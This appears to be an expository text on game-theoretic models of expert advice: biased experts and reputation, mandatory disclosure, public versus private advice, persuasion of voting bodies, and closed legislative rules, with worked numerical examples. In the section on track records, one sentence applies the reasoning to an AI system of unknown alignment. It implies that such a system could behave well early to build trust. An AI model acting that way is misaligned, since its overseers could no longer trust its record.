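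Morris's result depends on everyone knowing which answer a biased expert would favor. In Sobel's model, an enemy wants the body to choose 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 0, so neither answer is suspicious in itself, and a friend loses nothing by being honest.

### Stock recommendations

Investors usually know which way a conflicted analyst leans, since a bank that underwrites a company's shares wants them to sell. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, consider investors who can't tell whether a particular analyst has such a conflict. Any doubt rules out full revelation, because if honest analysts reported exact values and investors believed them, a conflicted analyst would quote a higher value. In equilibrium, analysts can instead use broad rating categories like those brokerages use.

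Morgan and Stocken also find that an analyst without a conflict can sometimes credibly convey bad news, but never good news. As with a known upward bias, a conflicted analyst has little reason to fake a bad report, but here honest analysts with good news also come under suspicion.

Actual ratings fit this pattern. Wang finds that recommendations from analysts whose firms have an underwriting relationship with the company differ from other analysts' recommendations only in the "Strong Buy" category. The underwriters' recommendations also perform worse when the company's prospects are more uncertain, which is when investors have the least other information to check them against.

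### Requiring disclosure

A lone expert can't credibly reveal its bias just by stating it before giving advice, as Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) show in *Communicating Bias* for a state spread evenly over 0 to 1. Suppose the bias is either 0.1 or 0.2. An expert with a bias of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.101 if it admits this, but only 0.066 if it claims a bias of 0.1. The deciding body could try to reward the admission by playing a more informative equilibrium with experts who admit to the larger bias. But *Communicating Bias* proves that any reward large enough to keep the more biased expert honest would also lead the less biased one to claim the larger bias.

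A regulator might be able to make experts disclose their biases, for example by requiring them to publish who pays them. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that in many settings both sides do better without disclosure. If the same two biases, 0.1 and 0.2, are equally likely and the body knows which one it faces, the less biased expert draws the line between "low" and "high" at 0.3 and the more biased one at 0.1. If the body doesn't know, it has to respond to a given message in the same way whichever expert sends it, and the lines move to about 0.25 and 0.15. The body's average loss then falls from 0.046 to 0.044, and the expert's from 0.071 to 0.066. Secrecy makes the less biased expert's advice worse, but here the improvement in the more biased expert's advice is larger.

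The gain is small and can disappear. If the larger bias is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the body does slightly better with disclosure. Its expected loss is then 0.057, compared with 0.059 without disclosure.

Secrecy helps far more when the body doesn't know the direction of the bias. Suppose the expert's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 upward or 0.1 downward, and that the expert names the action it wants, but never one below 0.1 or above 0.9. A report of 0.5 comes either from an expert who saw 0.4 and leans upward or from one who saw 0.6 and leans downward. The two are equally likely, so the body's best choice is also 0.5, and it follows the advice. The body's expected loss is about 0.009, compared with 0.031 if it knew the direction, and the expert's expected loss falls from 0.041 to less than 0.003.

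If the expert has a bias of 0.3 in an unknown direction, disclosing the direction would end communication, because a known bias above 1/4 leaves only babbling. The body's loss would rise from 0.054 to 0.083. The scheme works only if both directions are equally likely. If upward bias were more likely, the body would discount every report, and the expert would start to exaggerate. Li concludes more generally, in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, that when the direction is unknown, disclosure never benefits either side, and that the body does better when the possible biases are more evenly balanced.

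These comparisons assume that experts lose nothing by lying and that listeners draw the right conclusions. *De-biasing strategic communication* (Gesche, 2021) studies experts who are worse off when they lie, and shows that disclosure often makes their messages both more informative and more biased. Listeners who correct for the bias gain, but those who take the advice literally lose, so a disclosure rule can help professional investors at the expense of amateurs.

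### What a good record proves

How much a record should change the body's mind depends on how likely each kind of expert was to produce it:

odds of a friend afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a friend produces this record ÷ chance that an enemy does)

In the friend-and-enemy example with even stakes, a friend always gives a correct first answer and an enemy does so about 17 per cent of the time, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the expert is a friend by almost six. When the first stake is 1 and the second is 10, a correct first answer doesn't change the odds, and they are still unchanged after a dozen correct answers. In Morris's example, a correct "1" lowers the odds of good intentions by a quarter. A long record of accuracy therefore shows that the expert is competent, but it is evidence of good intentions only if a badly motivated expert would have been tempted to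 give a wrong answer. The same is true of an AI system whose alignment is unknown.

Starting a new adviser on small matters is common practice and limits the damage from incompetence, but it reveals little about motives if the adviser knows that larger matters will follow. Sometimes the deciding body can hide which decisions are large. If stakes of 1 and 10 come in random order and the expert can't tell which is which, an enemy behaves as it would with two stakes of 5.5. The body's expected loss is then 1.17, the same as if the stakes were split evenly. This works only if the expert can't guess the stakes from the question.

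The body's losses also depend on whether it can check outcomes. If it never learned the true state, an enemy could lie in both rounds without consequence, and the body's expected loss would be 1.76 however it arranged the stakes. If it learns the first state only half the time, an enemy is certain to be honest in the first round only when the first stake is below about 20 per cent of the second, compared with 39 per cent when it always learns the state. Occasional checking therefore makes an enemy more likely to lie early and less likely to be caught.

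Checking the outcome isn't enough to keep Morris's well-meaning expert honest, because saying "1" damages the expert's reputation even when the outcome proves it right. Morris shows that concern for reputation can support honesty if the expert can later prove what evidence it had, since the deciding body can then judge whether the advice was sincere. It can also support honesty if the expert's information is never wrong. He adds that a deciding body able to commit in advance to rewarding accurate advice would generally do so. His result applies to judgments that rest on tacit knowledge, such as a referee's opinion of a paper, where the expert has no separate evidence to show.

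## When the listener is a group that votes

Experts often advise groups whose members want different things. Gilligan and Krehbiel model the whole floor as a single player. This simplification is exact for some groups but badly misleading for others, because a group that votes can end up worse off after hearing the truth.

### When the median member stands in for everyone

Suppose the members must choose one number, such as a subsidy rate, and each member likes an outcome less the further it is from their favorite. Political scientists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Member i's favorite is θ + cᵢ, where θ is the state and cᵢ is a fixed leaning. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the member's favorite after any message is the average of the states still possible, plus cᵢ. A message therefore moves every favorite by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

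If a majority can amend freely, the median member's favorite wins. It beats any lower number because the median member and everyone with a higher favorite prefer it, and it beats any higher number for the same reason in reverse. The expert can change the outcome only by changing what the median member believes, so the partitions for a single listener still apply, with the bias measured from the median member.

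Suppose a committee has five members with leanings of −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.05 and 0.3, and its expert wants θ + 0.1. The median leaning is 0, so the bias is 0.1 and the expert can say only "low" or "high". If the member at −0.1 loses their seat to someone who leans 0.2, the median rises to 0.05. The bias then falls to 0.05, the expert can send three different messages instead of two, and the informational loss drops from 0.031 to 0.016. Replacing the member at −0.4 with one at −0.2 would not move the median, so the bias and the loss would stay the same.

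The five members disagree about the subsidy, but they all want the expert to reveal as much as possible because, as with a single listener, disagreement only adds a fixed amount to each member's expected loss.

The group can be treated as one listener in this way only if it makes a single decision on a single scale and its members know nothing relevant beyond what the expert tells all of them.

### Listeners who act separately

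Sometimes several people hear the same advice and then each make their own decision. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied the smallest such case, with two possible states and two listeners, Q and R. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the state. The expert cares about both choices. For each listener and each state, the model specifies how much the expert gains if that listener acts on the truth instead of believing the other state is true. A negative gain means the expert would rather deceive that listener in that state.

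In private, the expert can be honest with a listener only if neither of that listener's two numbers is negative. In public, both listeners hear the same claim, so honesty depends on the sum of their numbers for each state. This table gives an example of each of the five possible cases.

| Case | Gain from truth with Q (state 1, state 2) | Gain from truth with R | Sum | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
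|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | both | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | Q only | yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | neither | yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 | Q only | no |
| No communication | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −2, 2 | neither | no |

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate mutual discipline with a firm that talks to a bond-rating agency and a labor union. The firm always wants the agency to think it is profitable and the union to think it is struggling, so neither would believe it in private. A public claim of high profits improves the rating but also raises wage demands. In the table, a profitable firm gains 3 from the better rating and loses 1 in wages, while a struggling firm would gain only 1 from a false rating and lose 3 in wages, so both kinds of firm tell the truth. This works only if the stakes differ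 between the two states. If the rating were worth 3 and the wages 1 whether or not the firm was profitable, the firm would always claim high profits, and nobody would believe it.

Subversion is the reason to keep some advice private. A referee may write a less honest letter of recommendation if the candidate will read it, and heads of state who negotiate in public may only posture.

If the expert would be honest with each listener alone, it will also be honest with both together, because its gain from honesty is non-negative with each listener and so is the total. This guarantee depends on the expert's statements being unverifiable. When the expert can prove them, *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that mutual discipline disappears, and full revelation may be possible with each listener in private but not in public.

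An expert who could be believed may still prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay with the firm as long as the odds look even. If the boss wants to keep both, revealing the choice would drive one away. An expert facing a single listener with two actions can't have this reason for silence, because an honest expert can always bring about whichever action silence would have produced.

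*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends Crawford and Sobel's model, where the state θ can take any value from 0 to 1, to two listeners. Suppose an expert advises two regional governments, North and South, which each set their own subsidy. The expert prefers a subsidy of θ in both regions, but North wants θ + b₁ and South wants θ + b₂. In private, the expert talks to each region as if the other didn't exist. In public, if the expert cares equally about both, it behaves as if it faced one listener whose bias is the average of b₁ and b₂.

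The average appears because of the squared losses. If a public message leads both regions to believe that the state is x above its true value, North misses the expert's target by x + b₁ and South by x + b₂, and

(x + b₁)² + (x + b₂)² = 2(x + b̄)² + (b₁ − b₂)²/2

where b̄ is the average. The last term doesn't depend on what the expert says, so only b̄ affects its choice of words.

If the biases are +b and −b, their average is zero and the expert can be completely honest, however large b is. Overstating the state would bring South closer to the expert's target but push North further away, and the loss on North would exceed the gain on South. With biases of 0.1 and −0.1, each region would learn only "low" or "high" from a private message, with an informational loss of 0.031, but both learn the exact state from a public one. If the biases only nearly cancel, as with 0.1 and −0.08, the average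 is 0.01 and the public message can still distinguish seven intervals, for a loss of about 0.003.

Private talk works better when one listener is extreme and the other is not. If North agrees with the expert and South has a bias of 0.5, the expert can tell North everything in private, but no public message can be informative because the two listeners' biases average 0.25. When South's bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, South learns nothing from private talk. In that range, under the formulas for the uniform case, the expert prefers to speak publicly only if South's bias is below about 0.29.

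The expert can also combine public and private advice. In Goltsman and Pavlov's example with biases of 0 and 0.25, the expert announces publicly whether the state is above or below 0.732. If it is above, the expert privately gives North the exact figure. If it is below, the expert adds nothing, even though it and North want the same thing. The expert's expected loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public advice and 0.146 for the best purely private advice. The expert withholds the lower figures because, if North always learned the exact state, the public announcement would matter only to South, and South would have no reason to believe it.

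These results apply to listeners who act on their own. When listeners vote, opposing biases no longer balance in this way. Suppose three regions have biases of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5. If they set separate subsidies after a public message, their average bias of 0.13 is small enough for the expert to credibly say "low" or "high". If they vote on one common subsidy, the median bias of 0.4 is what matters, and it is too large for the expert to tell them anything useful.

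### How the truth can hurt every voter

Many votes are about who gains and who loses, and in these votes the members can't be placed in a fixed order on one scale. For example, three members vote by majority on a proposal that would make one of them lose 3 and the other two gain 1 each. Each member is equally likely to be the one who loses. An expert knows who would lose and always wants the proposal to pass.

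Without advice, each member expects (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3 from the proposal, so all three vote against it and everyone gets 0. If the expert truthfully announces who will lose, the other two members pass the proposal because each expects to gain 1. This happens whoever the loser is, so truthful advice lowers each member's expected payoff before the announcement from 0 to −1/3.

The members have good reason to believe the expert. Whichever member it names, the other two will vote yes, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong one. Even a grudge against one member would give it no reason to lie, because the announcement doesn't change who pays.

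*Expert advice to a voting body* (Schnakenberg 2015) models an expert who privately knows what a proposal would do and speaks to the voters before they decide whether to adopt it. The model allows policies with any number of dimensions and covers a broad class of voting rules. The paper shows that the expert can sometimes manipulate the vote in a way that lowers every voter's expected payoff, as calculated before anyone hears the advice.

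The expert doesn't always have to reveal the whole truth to do this. Schnakenberg's (2014) dissertation, *Communication in Collective Choice Environments*, describes experts who obscure information to appeal to different coalitions at different times. In a variant of the example, the proposal gives one member 2 and takes 1.5 from each of the other two. Every member again expects −1/3, and if the members knew the winner, the two losers would vote the proposal down. The expert instead names just one of the losers, chosen at random. The remaining two each have an even chance of being the winner and expect to gain 0.25, so they vote yes. Full disclosure would protect the members here, although it harms them in the original example.

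A babbling equilibrium also exists in these examples, and all three members prefer it. With a single listener, the informative equilibrium was a natural prediction because both sides expected to do better under it. That argument fails here because only the expert prefers the informative equilibrium.

An agreement among the members to ignore the expert would be hard to keep. If member A alone promises to vote no whatever the expert says, the proposal passes only when B and C both vote yes, which happens only when A is the loser. A then expects −1, which is worse than the −1/3 from listening. B and C each expect 1/3, so neither has a reason to join A's boycott.

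The example assumes that members can't make deals. If they could, the named loser would pay one of the others 1.5 to vote no, which is more than the 1 that member would get from passage. Legislators often trade votes and favors, so the harm should be most serious where such deals are hard to make, for example when there are many losers or the vote comes soon after the advice.

### Which voting rules allow it

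Schnakenberg's condition concerns *preference cycles*. Suppose voter A ranks three policies in the order x, y, z, while B ranks them y, z, x and C ranks them z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each member does. Schnakenberg proves that every voting rule that allows such cycles also allows an expert to persuade the voters to their own disadvantage.

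Cycles and harmful persuasion are related because neither can occur if one member belongs to every winning coalition. In the cycle above, A and C prefer x to y, A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x. A member of every winning coalition would have to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which is impossible. That member also couldn't lose on average from an expert's advice, because nothing would pass unless the member expected to gain from it.

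If nobody has such a veto, harmful cases are easy to construct. Suppose there are several winning coalitions, with each member left out of at least one, and the state determines which coalition gains a little from the proposal while everyone outside it loses a lot. When the expert truthfully announces the state, the favored coalition passes the proposal. If the losses are large enough, every member expects to be worse off.

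When members differ only on a single scale, the median member is on the winning side of every majority vote between two policies. The median member is therefore as well protected as a member with a veto, which is why the expert's advice did no harm in the subsidy example.

Unanimity gives every member a veto and so removes the effect. In the three-member example, the member whom the expert names votes no, the proposal fails, and everyone gets 0. Giving a veto to one member protects only that member:

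| Arrangement, with majority rule unless stated | When the proposal passes | A expects | B and C each expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | never | 0 | 0 |
| Expert names the loser | always | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Expert names the loser, A always votes no | only if A is the loser | −1 | 1/3 |
| Expert names the loser, A has a veto | unless A is the loser | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Expert names the loser, unanimity | never | 0 | 0 |

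A larger required majority makes the problem rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose q votes out of n are enough to pass a proposal, n − q members chosen at random lose L each, and the rest gain 1. If the expert names the losers, the proposal passes. Before the losers are named, every member expects to lose on average if L is greater than q/(n − q). In a body of 100, this threshold is about 1.04 with 51 votes required, 1.5 with 60 and about 2 with 67. It reaches 99 with 99 votes required, when only one member can be outvoted.

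Unanimity also blocks proposals that would benefit the group. Suppose one member loses 1 from a proposal and the other two gain 2 each. Before knowing who will lose, every member expects to gain 1. Majority rule passes the proposal even if the members learn who the loser is, but unanimity passes it only if nobody knows. Under unanimity, an expert who supports the proposal will therefore keep quiet, while one who opposes it can defeat it by truthfully naming the loser. In a large body, almost any reform harms someone, so informed members under unanimity will reject nearly every reform unless the winners can compensate the losers.

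Unanimity also combines members' knowledge poorly. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) propose giving each member three choices: consent, dissent or veto. A reform passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes it. A member with weak doubts can vote against a reform without blocking it alone, while a member who would clearly be harmed can still block it. This solves part of the information problem, but the bias toward the status quo remains, because a member named as a loser would veto the reform as readily as they would vote no under unanimity.

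### Limiting what the expert may say, and to whom

Another approach keeps majority rule and restricts the advice. Schnakenberg (2017), in *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, compares three remedies: letting the expert only endorse or oppose a proposal, encouraging competition between experts, and having voters consider one dimension at a time. None completely prevents harmful persuasion, but simple endorsements avoid the worst of it while still allowing advice that helps the voters.

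In the three-member example, an expert who can say only "pass" or "reject" will always say "pass", so the members learn nothing, vote no and avoid the loss. An expert who sometimes opposed proposals could still tell them something useful. Adding a rival expert who wants the proposal to fail wouldn't necessarily help, because there would still be an equilibrium in which the members believe the supportive expert and ignore the rival.

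The expert's influence on a voting group also depends on whether it speaks in public or in private. Suppose it meets the three members one at a time and would like to assure each of them that someone else will pay. If every vote goes as expected, the expert needs only two yes votes, so it could tell the loser the truth. But if a supporter might be absent or vote the wrong way, a third yes is worth having, so the expert will reassure everyone and the members should ignore it. In public, the expert can't reassure one member without warning another, which makes it credible. This is close to what Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline, except that here the expert's credibility harms the members.

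Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, reach a related conclusion about comparative claims, such as the seller's statement that one good is better than the other. An expert whose preferences don't depend on the state can always make some credible comparisons, and a single listener gains by hearing them. Several listeners can end up worse off for hearing them because of how they respond to one another.

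Lobbyists seem well placed to use such comparisons, since they can stress different effects of a bill to different legislators. Schnakenberg (2017), in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, models interest groups that tailor their messages to different winning coalitions. When access is costly, the groups prefer to inform legislators who already agree with them, who then persuade less sympathetic colleagues. This could explain why groups so often lobby their allies, which is puzzling if the purpose of lobbying is to change minds. In this model too, lobbying leaves legislators worse off on average.

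In *Persuasive lobbying with allied legislators*, an interest group makes public claims and gives verifiable evidence to a few chosen legislators. Legislators who lean toward the group are more willing to endorse its policy, but if they lean too far, their endorsement doesn't persuade a majority, so the group's closest allies aren't always the most useful.

Even an informed committee member with no bias may withhold evidence. Guo (2021), in *Information transmission and voting*, considers a three-member committee with one member who leans left, one who leans right and one who is unbiased. If the unbiased member has evidence and can show it privately to the others, that member sometimes withholds it so that the other two votes cancel out, leaving the unbiased member to decide the outcome alone.

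### When members have information of their own

So far the members have known only what the expert told them, but real members have their own evidence, and advice can lead them to disregard it. Suppose five members want the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and each has independent evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. If they all vote on their own evidence, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. An unbiased expert who is right 80 per cent of the time then advises all five. Each member trusts the expert more than their own evidence. If they all follow the advice, the group is right only 80 per cent of the time, and no member can improve the result by changing only their own vote.

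The same advice would raise a single decision-maker's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. The group could gain too. If it followed the expert unless at least four members had evidence to the contrary, it would be right about 88 per cent of the time. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) reports laboratory evidence that expert opinions can help or harm groups with common interests.

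*Using cheap talk to polarize or unify a group of decision makers* (Jeong, 2019) shows that a biased expert can exploit this tendency even when voters have private information and know that the expert has an interest in the result. A simple message can polarize or unify their opinions so that they set aside their own information and vote as the expert wishes.

*Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* finds that a biased expert sharply reduces the advantage of a large committee. When one voter decides alone, the expert's persuasion never makes the decision worse. In larger committees of the best size, persuasion improves the decision when the expert's preferences are unlikely to match the voters' and worsens it when they are likely to match. A plausible explanation for this counterintuitive result is that members rely too much on an expert they have reason to trust, as in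 the five-member case.

The most recent of these models, *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025), also favors a single decision-maker, the committee's most demanding member. A lobbyist provides information to a committee whose members can also investigate for themselves, and who differ in how much assurance they need before approving a policy. The lobbyist can ensure that any committee is at least as likely to approve as its most demanding member would be alone. That member, deciding alone, always enacts good policies, so no committee can approve fewer bad ones. This result depends on members disagreeing about how much evidence is enough. In the three-member example, they disagree about who should bear the loss, and a member deciding alone would pass the proposal whenever the loss fell on someone else.

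## Giving up the right to amend in return for information

So far the deciding body has been free to respond to advice however it liked, but legislatures sometimes give up part of that freedom. When the US House of Representatives considers a committee's bill under an open rule, members may amend it. Under a closed rule, they can only pass it as written or keep the existing policy, known as the *status quo*.

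It is puzzling that a majority would agree to a closed rule. Since 1883 a simple majority of the House has been able to adopt a special order that restricts amendments to a particular bill, so a majority that wanted to amend could presumably vote the restriction down. Krehbiel (1986), in *A Rationale for Restrictive Rules*, observes that members often vote for such restrictions while claiming to dislike them. Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu point out that, beyond Congress too, members of legislatures, boards and councils almost always have equal votes but usually have unequal control over procedure.

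Gilligan and Krehbiel argued that a closed rule lets the floor learn more from the committee's bill and gives the committee a stronger reason to study the subject. Before that, political scientists had mostly explained committees as a way of sharing out favors, with each group of members getting its way on the subject it cared about most.

### The order of play

Gilligan and Krehbiel's game has two players, the floor and one committee, who move in this order:

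1. The floor chooses an open or a closed rule and can't change it later.
2. The committee decides whether to pay a cost, k, to learn the state. The floor sees whether the committee paid, but not what it learned.
3. The committee proposes a bill.
4. The floor works out what it can from the bill and decides. Under the open rule it may adopt any policy. Under the closed rule it must choose between the bill and the status quo.

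As in the farm example, the outcome is p + ω, and the floor wants it to be 0 while the committee wants it to be b. The value of ω is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the status quo is a policy of p = −1/2. To match the running case, let the state be θ = 1 − ω and the action be a = p + 1. The outcome is then a − θ, so the floor wants a to equal θ and the committee wants it to equal θ + b. The status quo becomes a = 0.5, which is also what a floor with no information would choose.

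Under the open rule, the bill is cheap talk. At a bias of 0.1, the floor therefore adopts either 0.15 or 0.65, and its expected loss is 0.031. The committee's expected loss is 0.041 before the cost of learning.

Both sides could often do better than these outcomes. Gilligan and Krehbiel check whether the outcome lies between the floor's and the committee's ideal policies, because if it doesn't, both would prefer to move the policy in the same direction. Under the open rule at this bias, the outcome lies between them in only 20 per cent of states. If the state is 0.9, for example, the floor adopts 0.65, although it would have wanted 0.9 and the committee 1.0.

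### What the floor can infer when it can't amend

Suppose the floor has chosen a closed rule and the committee learns that the state is 0.2. The committee wants 0.3 and proposes it. The floor infers that the state is 0.2 and would like to amend the bill to 0.2, but it can only choose between 0.3 and the status quo of 0.5. Since 0.3 is closer to 0.2, the floor passes the bill. The committee gets the policy it wants, so it has no reason to misrepresent the state.

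Now suppose the state is 0.55. The committee wants 0.65, but a floor that knew the state would keep the status quo of 0.5, because 0.5 is 0.05 from the floor's ideal and 0.65 is 0.10 away. An honest bill would fail, so the committee is tempted to propose the bill it would propose in a higher state. If the floor would pass a bill of 0.75, for example, the committee would propose it, because 0.75 is 0.10 from what the committee wants and the status quo is 0.15 away.

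In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the floor rejects every bill between 0.5 and 0.9, believing that the state is between 0.4 and 0.6. A committee that wants a policy above the status quo of 0.5 therefore has to propose at least 0.9. When the state is 0.55, the committee's ideal policy is 0.65, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.9, so it doesn't propose such a bill. It is indifferent when the state is 0.6 and proposes 0.9 or more when the state is higher.

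| State | Policy adopted | Policy minus state | Contribution to the floor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | state + 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0040 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5, the status quo | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.0087 |
| 0.8 to 1 | state + 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0020 |

When the floor sees a bill of 0.9, it knows only that the state is between 0.6 and 0.8. The average of those states, 0.7, is as far from 0.9 as from 0.5, so the floor is just willing to pass the bill. More than half of the floor's total loss comes from this fifth of the states, where the policy is well above what the floor would have chosen.

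In general, the committee gets its ideal policy when the state is below 1/2 − b or above 1/2 + 3b. In between, the floor learns only which of two intervals the state is in, and each interval has length 2b. The expected losses are

floor: (4b)³/12 + b²

committee: (4b)³/12, plus k if it learned the state

At b = 0.1, the floor loses about 0.015 and the committee about 0.005 before its learning cost. The informational loss has fallen from 0.031 to 0.005, and the distributional loss of 0.010 has shifted from the committee to the floor. The floor accepts this because its informational loss falls by more than 0.025. The committee gains even more, as its total loss falls by about 0.035. The outcome now lies between the two ideals in 70 per cent of states.

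### Paying the committee to learn

These figures assume that the committee already knows the state, but learning it through hearings and staff work takes money and time. Under the open rule, learning the state reduces the committee's expected loss from 0.093 to 0.041, so the committee will bear a cost of at most 0.053 to learn it. Under the closed rule, an uninformed committee's expected loss is again 0.093, because it can't persuade the floor to abandon the status quo. Learning the state reduces this loss to 0.005, so the committee will bear a cost of up to 0.088.

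| Cost of learning | Who learns | Floor's loss, open rule | Floor's loss, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.053 | the committee, under either rule | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 0.053 to 0.088 | the committee, only under the closed rule | 0.083 | 0.015 |
| above 0.088 | nobody | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The floor gains most from the closed rule in the middle row, where the committee chooses to learn because the rule lets it obtain policies closer to its own ideal. At this bias, the floor never does worse by giving up amendments, and it does strictly better unless learning takes too much effort under both rules.

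The committee may still learn too little, because it ignores the floor's gain when it decides. Under the open rule, learning is worth 0.053 to each side and 0.105 to both together, but the committee will spend at most 0.053 on it. Under the closed rule, the joint gain is 0.156 and the committee will spend at most 0.088. The committee ignores a smaller share of the joint gain under the closed rule, but if research costs between 0.088 and 0.156, both sides would still gain if the floor contributed to it.

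Gilligan and Krehbiel mention this remedy and also suggest changing the committee's members. Suppose learning costs 0.06. Under the open rule, a committee with a bias of 0.1 won't study the subject, but one with a bias of 0.05 will, because it accepts a cost of up to 0.067. The floor's loss is then 0.016, almost the same as with the more biased committee under a closed rule. A legislature that can appoint a moderate committee therefore has less need to restrict amendments, although a closed rule with this committee would reduce the floor's loss further, to 0.003.

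In this example, it makes little difference whether the floor can see that the committee is informed. Suppose the floor can't tell and assumes that it is. Under the closed rule, an uninformed committee would like to pass 0.6, but the floor rejects that bill. The nearest policy the committee can get is still 0.5, so its limit remains 0.088. Under the open rule, the committee can pretend to have learned that the state is high and get 0.65, which is closer to 0.6 than the status quo is. The committee therefore loses less by being uninformed, and its limit falls from 0.053 to 0.045.

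### How biased the committee can be

The floor's distributional loss grows with the square of the bias, and the informational loss under the closed rule grows even faster. If the committee would learn under either rule, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium gives the floor a reason to restrict amendments only when the bias is small enough. For biases between 1/12 and 1/4, the open rule allows two intervals and costs the floor 1/48 + b². The b² appears under both rules and cancels, so the closed rule is better when

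(4b)³/12 < 1/48, which gives b < 0.157

| Bias | Floor's loss, open rule | Floor's loss, closed rule | Highest learning cost, open rule | Highest learning cost, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.067 | 0.085 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.088 |
| 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.088 |
| 1/6 | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.086 |

In the last row, the floor would choose the open rule if the committee were sure to learn anyway. But when learning costs 0.05, no one learns under the open rule and the floor's loss is 0.083, so the floor still does better with the closed rule. The highest learning cost the committee will accept under the closed rule hardly changes from row to row, because a more biased committee conveys less information but gains more by moving policy toward its own ideal.

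Gilligan and Krehbiel also describe a second threshold, at a bias of about 0.2, above which the floor prefers the open rule however much effort learning takes. But their closed-rule formula fails once the bias, b, exceeds 1/6. The states that the floor can't identify exactly run up to 1/2 + 3b, which is then past the top of the scale, so the formula includes losses from states that can't occur.

The 0.157 threshold is also less firm than it looks, because the closed rule has better equilibria. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that when all committee members lean the same way, the floor's informational gain from a closed rule exceeds its distributional loss, however far apart the floor and committee are. Every equilibrium with such a committee still leaves some information unused, but the closed rule wastes less. When committee members lean in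 opposite directions, the open rule can be fully efficient.

The running case shows where the improvement can come from. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the floor rejects everything between 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose it makes one exception and passes a compromise bill of 0.7. At b = 0.1, the committee then behaves as follows:

- between 0.4 and 0.5, it leaves the status quo in place
- between 0.5 and 0.7, it proposes the compromise of 0.7
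- between 0.7 and 0.8, it proposes 0.9
- in all other states, it proposes its own ideal, as before

A committee that sees 0.5 wants 0.6, so it is indifferent between the status quo and the compromise. A committee that sees 0.7 is indifferent between 0.7 and 0.9. When the floor sees the compromise bill, it takes the average state to be 0.6, so it is just willing to pass the bill. The floor's loss falls from 0.015 to 0.011 and the committee's from 0.005 to 0.001, so both prefer this equilibrium.

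Similar compromises also reduce the floor's loss when the bias is larger. At b = 0.2, suppose the floor passes any bill from 0.2 to 0.5 and one higher bill, 0.9. The committee proposes its ideal in states below 0.3, keeps the status quo between 0.3 and 0.5, and proposes 0.9 in all higher states. The floor loses 0.036, compared with 0.061 under the open rule. At b = 0.3, cheap talk under an open rule conveys nothing, and the floor loses 0.083. With a closed rule and a single higher bill of 0.7, it loses 0.055.

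If the two sides settle on one of the better equilibria, the case for closed rules doesn't depend on the committee being moderate. Gilligan and Krehbiel's threshold applies if the floor treats every modest increase with suspicion. The rule doesn't determine which equilibrium a legislature will reach.

### Whether the floor can keep its promise

All of this depends on the floor keeping to the closed rule after it sees the bill. Suppose again that the state is 0.2 and the committee proposes 0.3. The floor can infer the state exactly and would gain by amending the bill to 0.2. If the committee expects this, it won't propose a bill that reveals the state, and its proposal becomes cheap talk again.

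In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium with b = 0.1, a floor that broke its promise not to amend without warning would reduce its expected loss on that bill from 0.015 to about 0.001. If the committee never trusted it again, the floor's expected loss on each later bill would be 0.031 instead of 0.015. If similar bills keep coming indefinitely, the floor does better by keeping its promise as long as it gives each bill at least 47 per cent of the weight of the one before. If the committee also stopped studying the subject, later losses would be 0.083 and the required weight would fall to about 17 per cent. A legislature that expects to keep needing its committees may therefore honor closed rules even when nothing forces it to, but a majority that expects to lose the next election has less reason to do so.

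Gilligan and Krehbiel acknowledge that their model's order of moves differs from the House's, where the Rules Committee writes the terms of debate and the floor votes on them after the committee proposing a bill has reported it. They argue that the House comes close to making a binding promise by leaving procedure to the Speaker, other party leaders and the members of the Rules Committee. These people tend to be senior, to expect long careers and to hold moderate views, so they have reputations to protect and little wish to favor an extreme faction. Precedents and standing rules also make it harder for a majority to change procedure for one bill.

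The standing rules do not make the promise entirely secure. According to *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, once a House majority has adopted them, members can change them only by unanimous consent, after a two-thirds vote to suspend the rules, or on a report from the Rules Committee. But the paper also raises the question of whether the House can commit itself to obeying these restrictions. If a majority could disregard them, the promise would again depend on reputation.

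If the floor acts as a single player and chooses the rule after seeing the bill, it can never gain from a closed rule, because an open rule lets it pass the same bill and gives it other options. This argument doesn't hold for a group whose members disagree on several issues, because a member who votes for an open rule can't control which amendments the others will pass.

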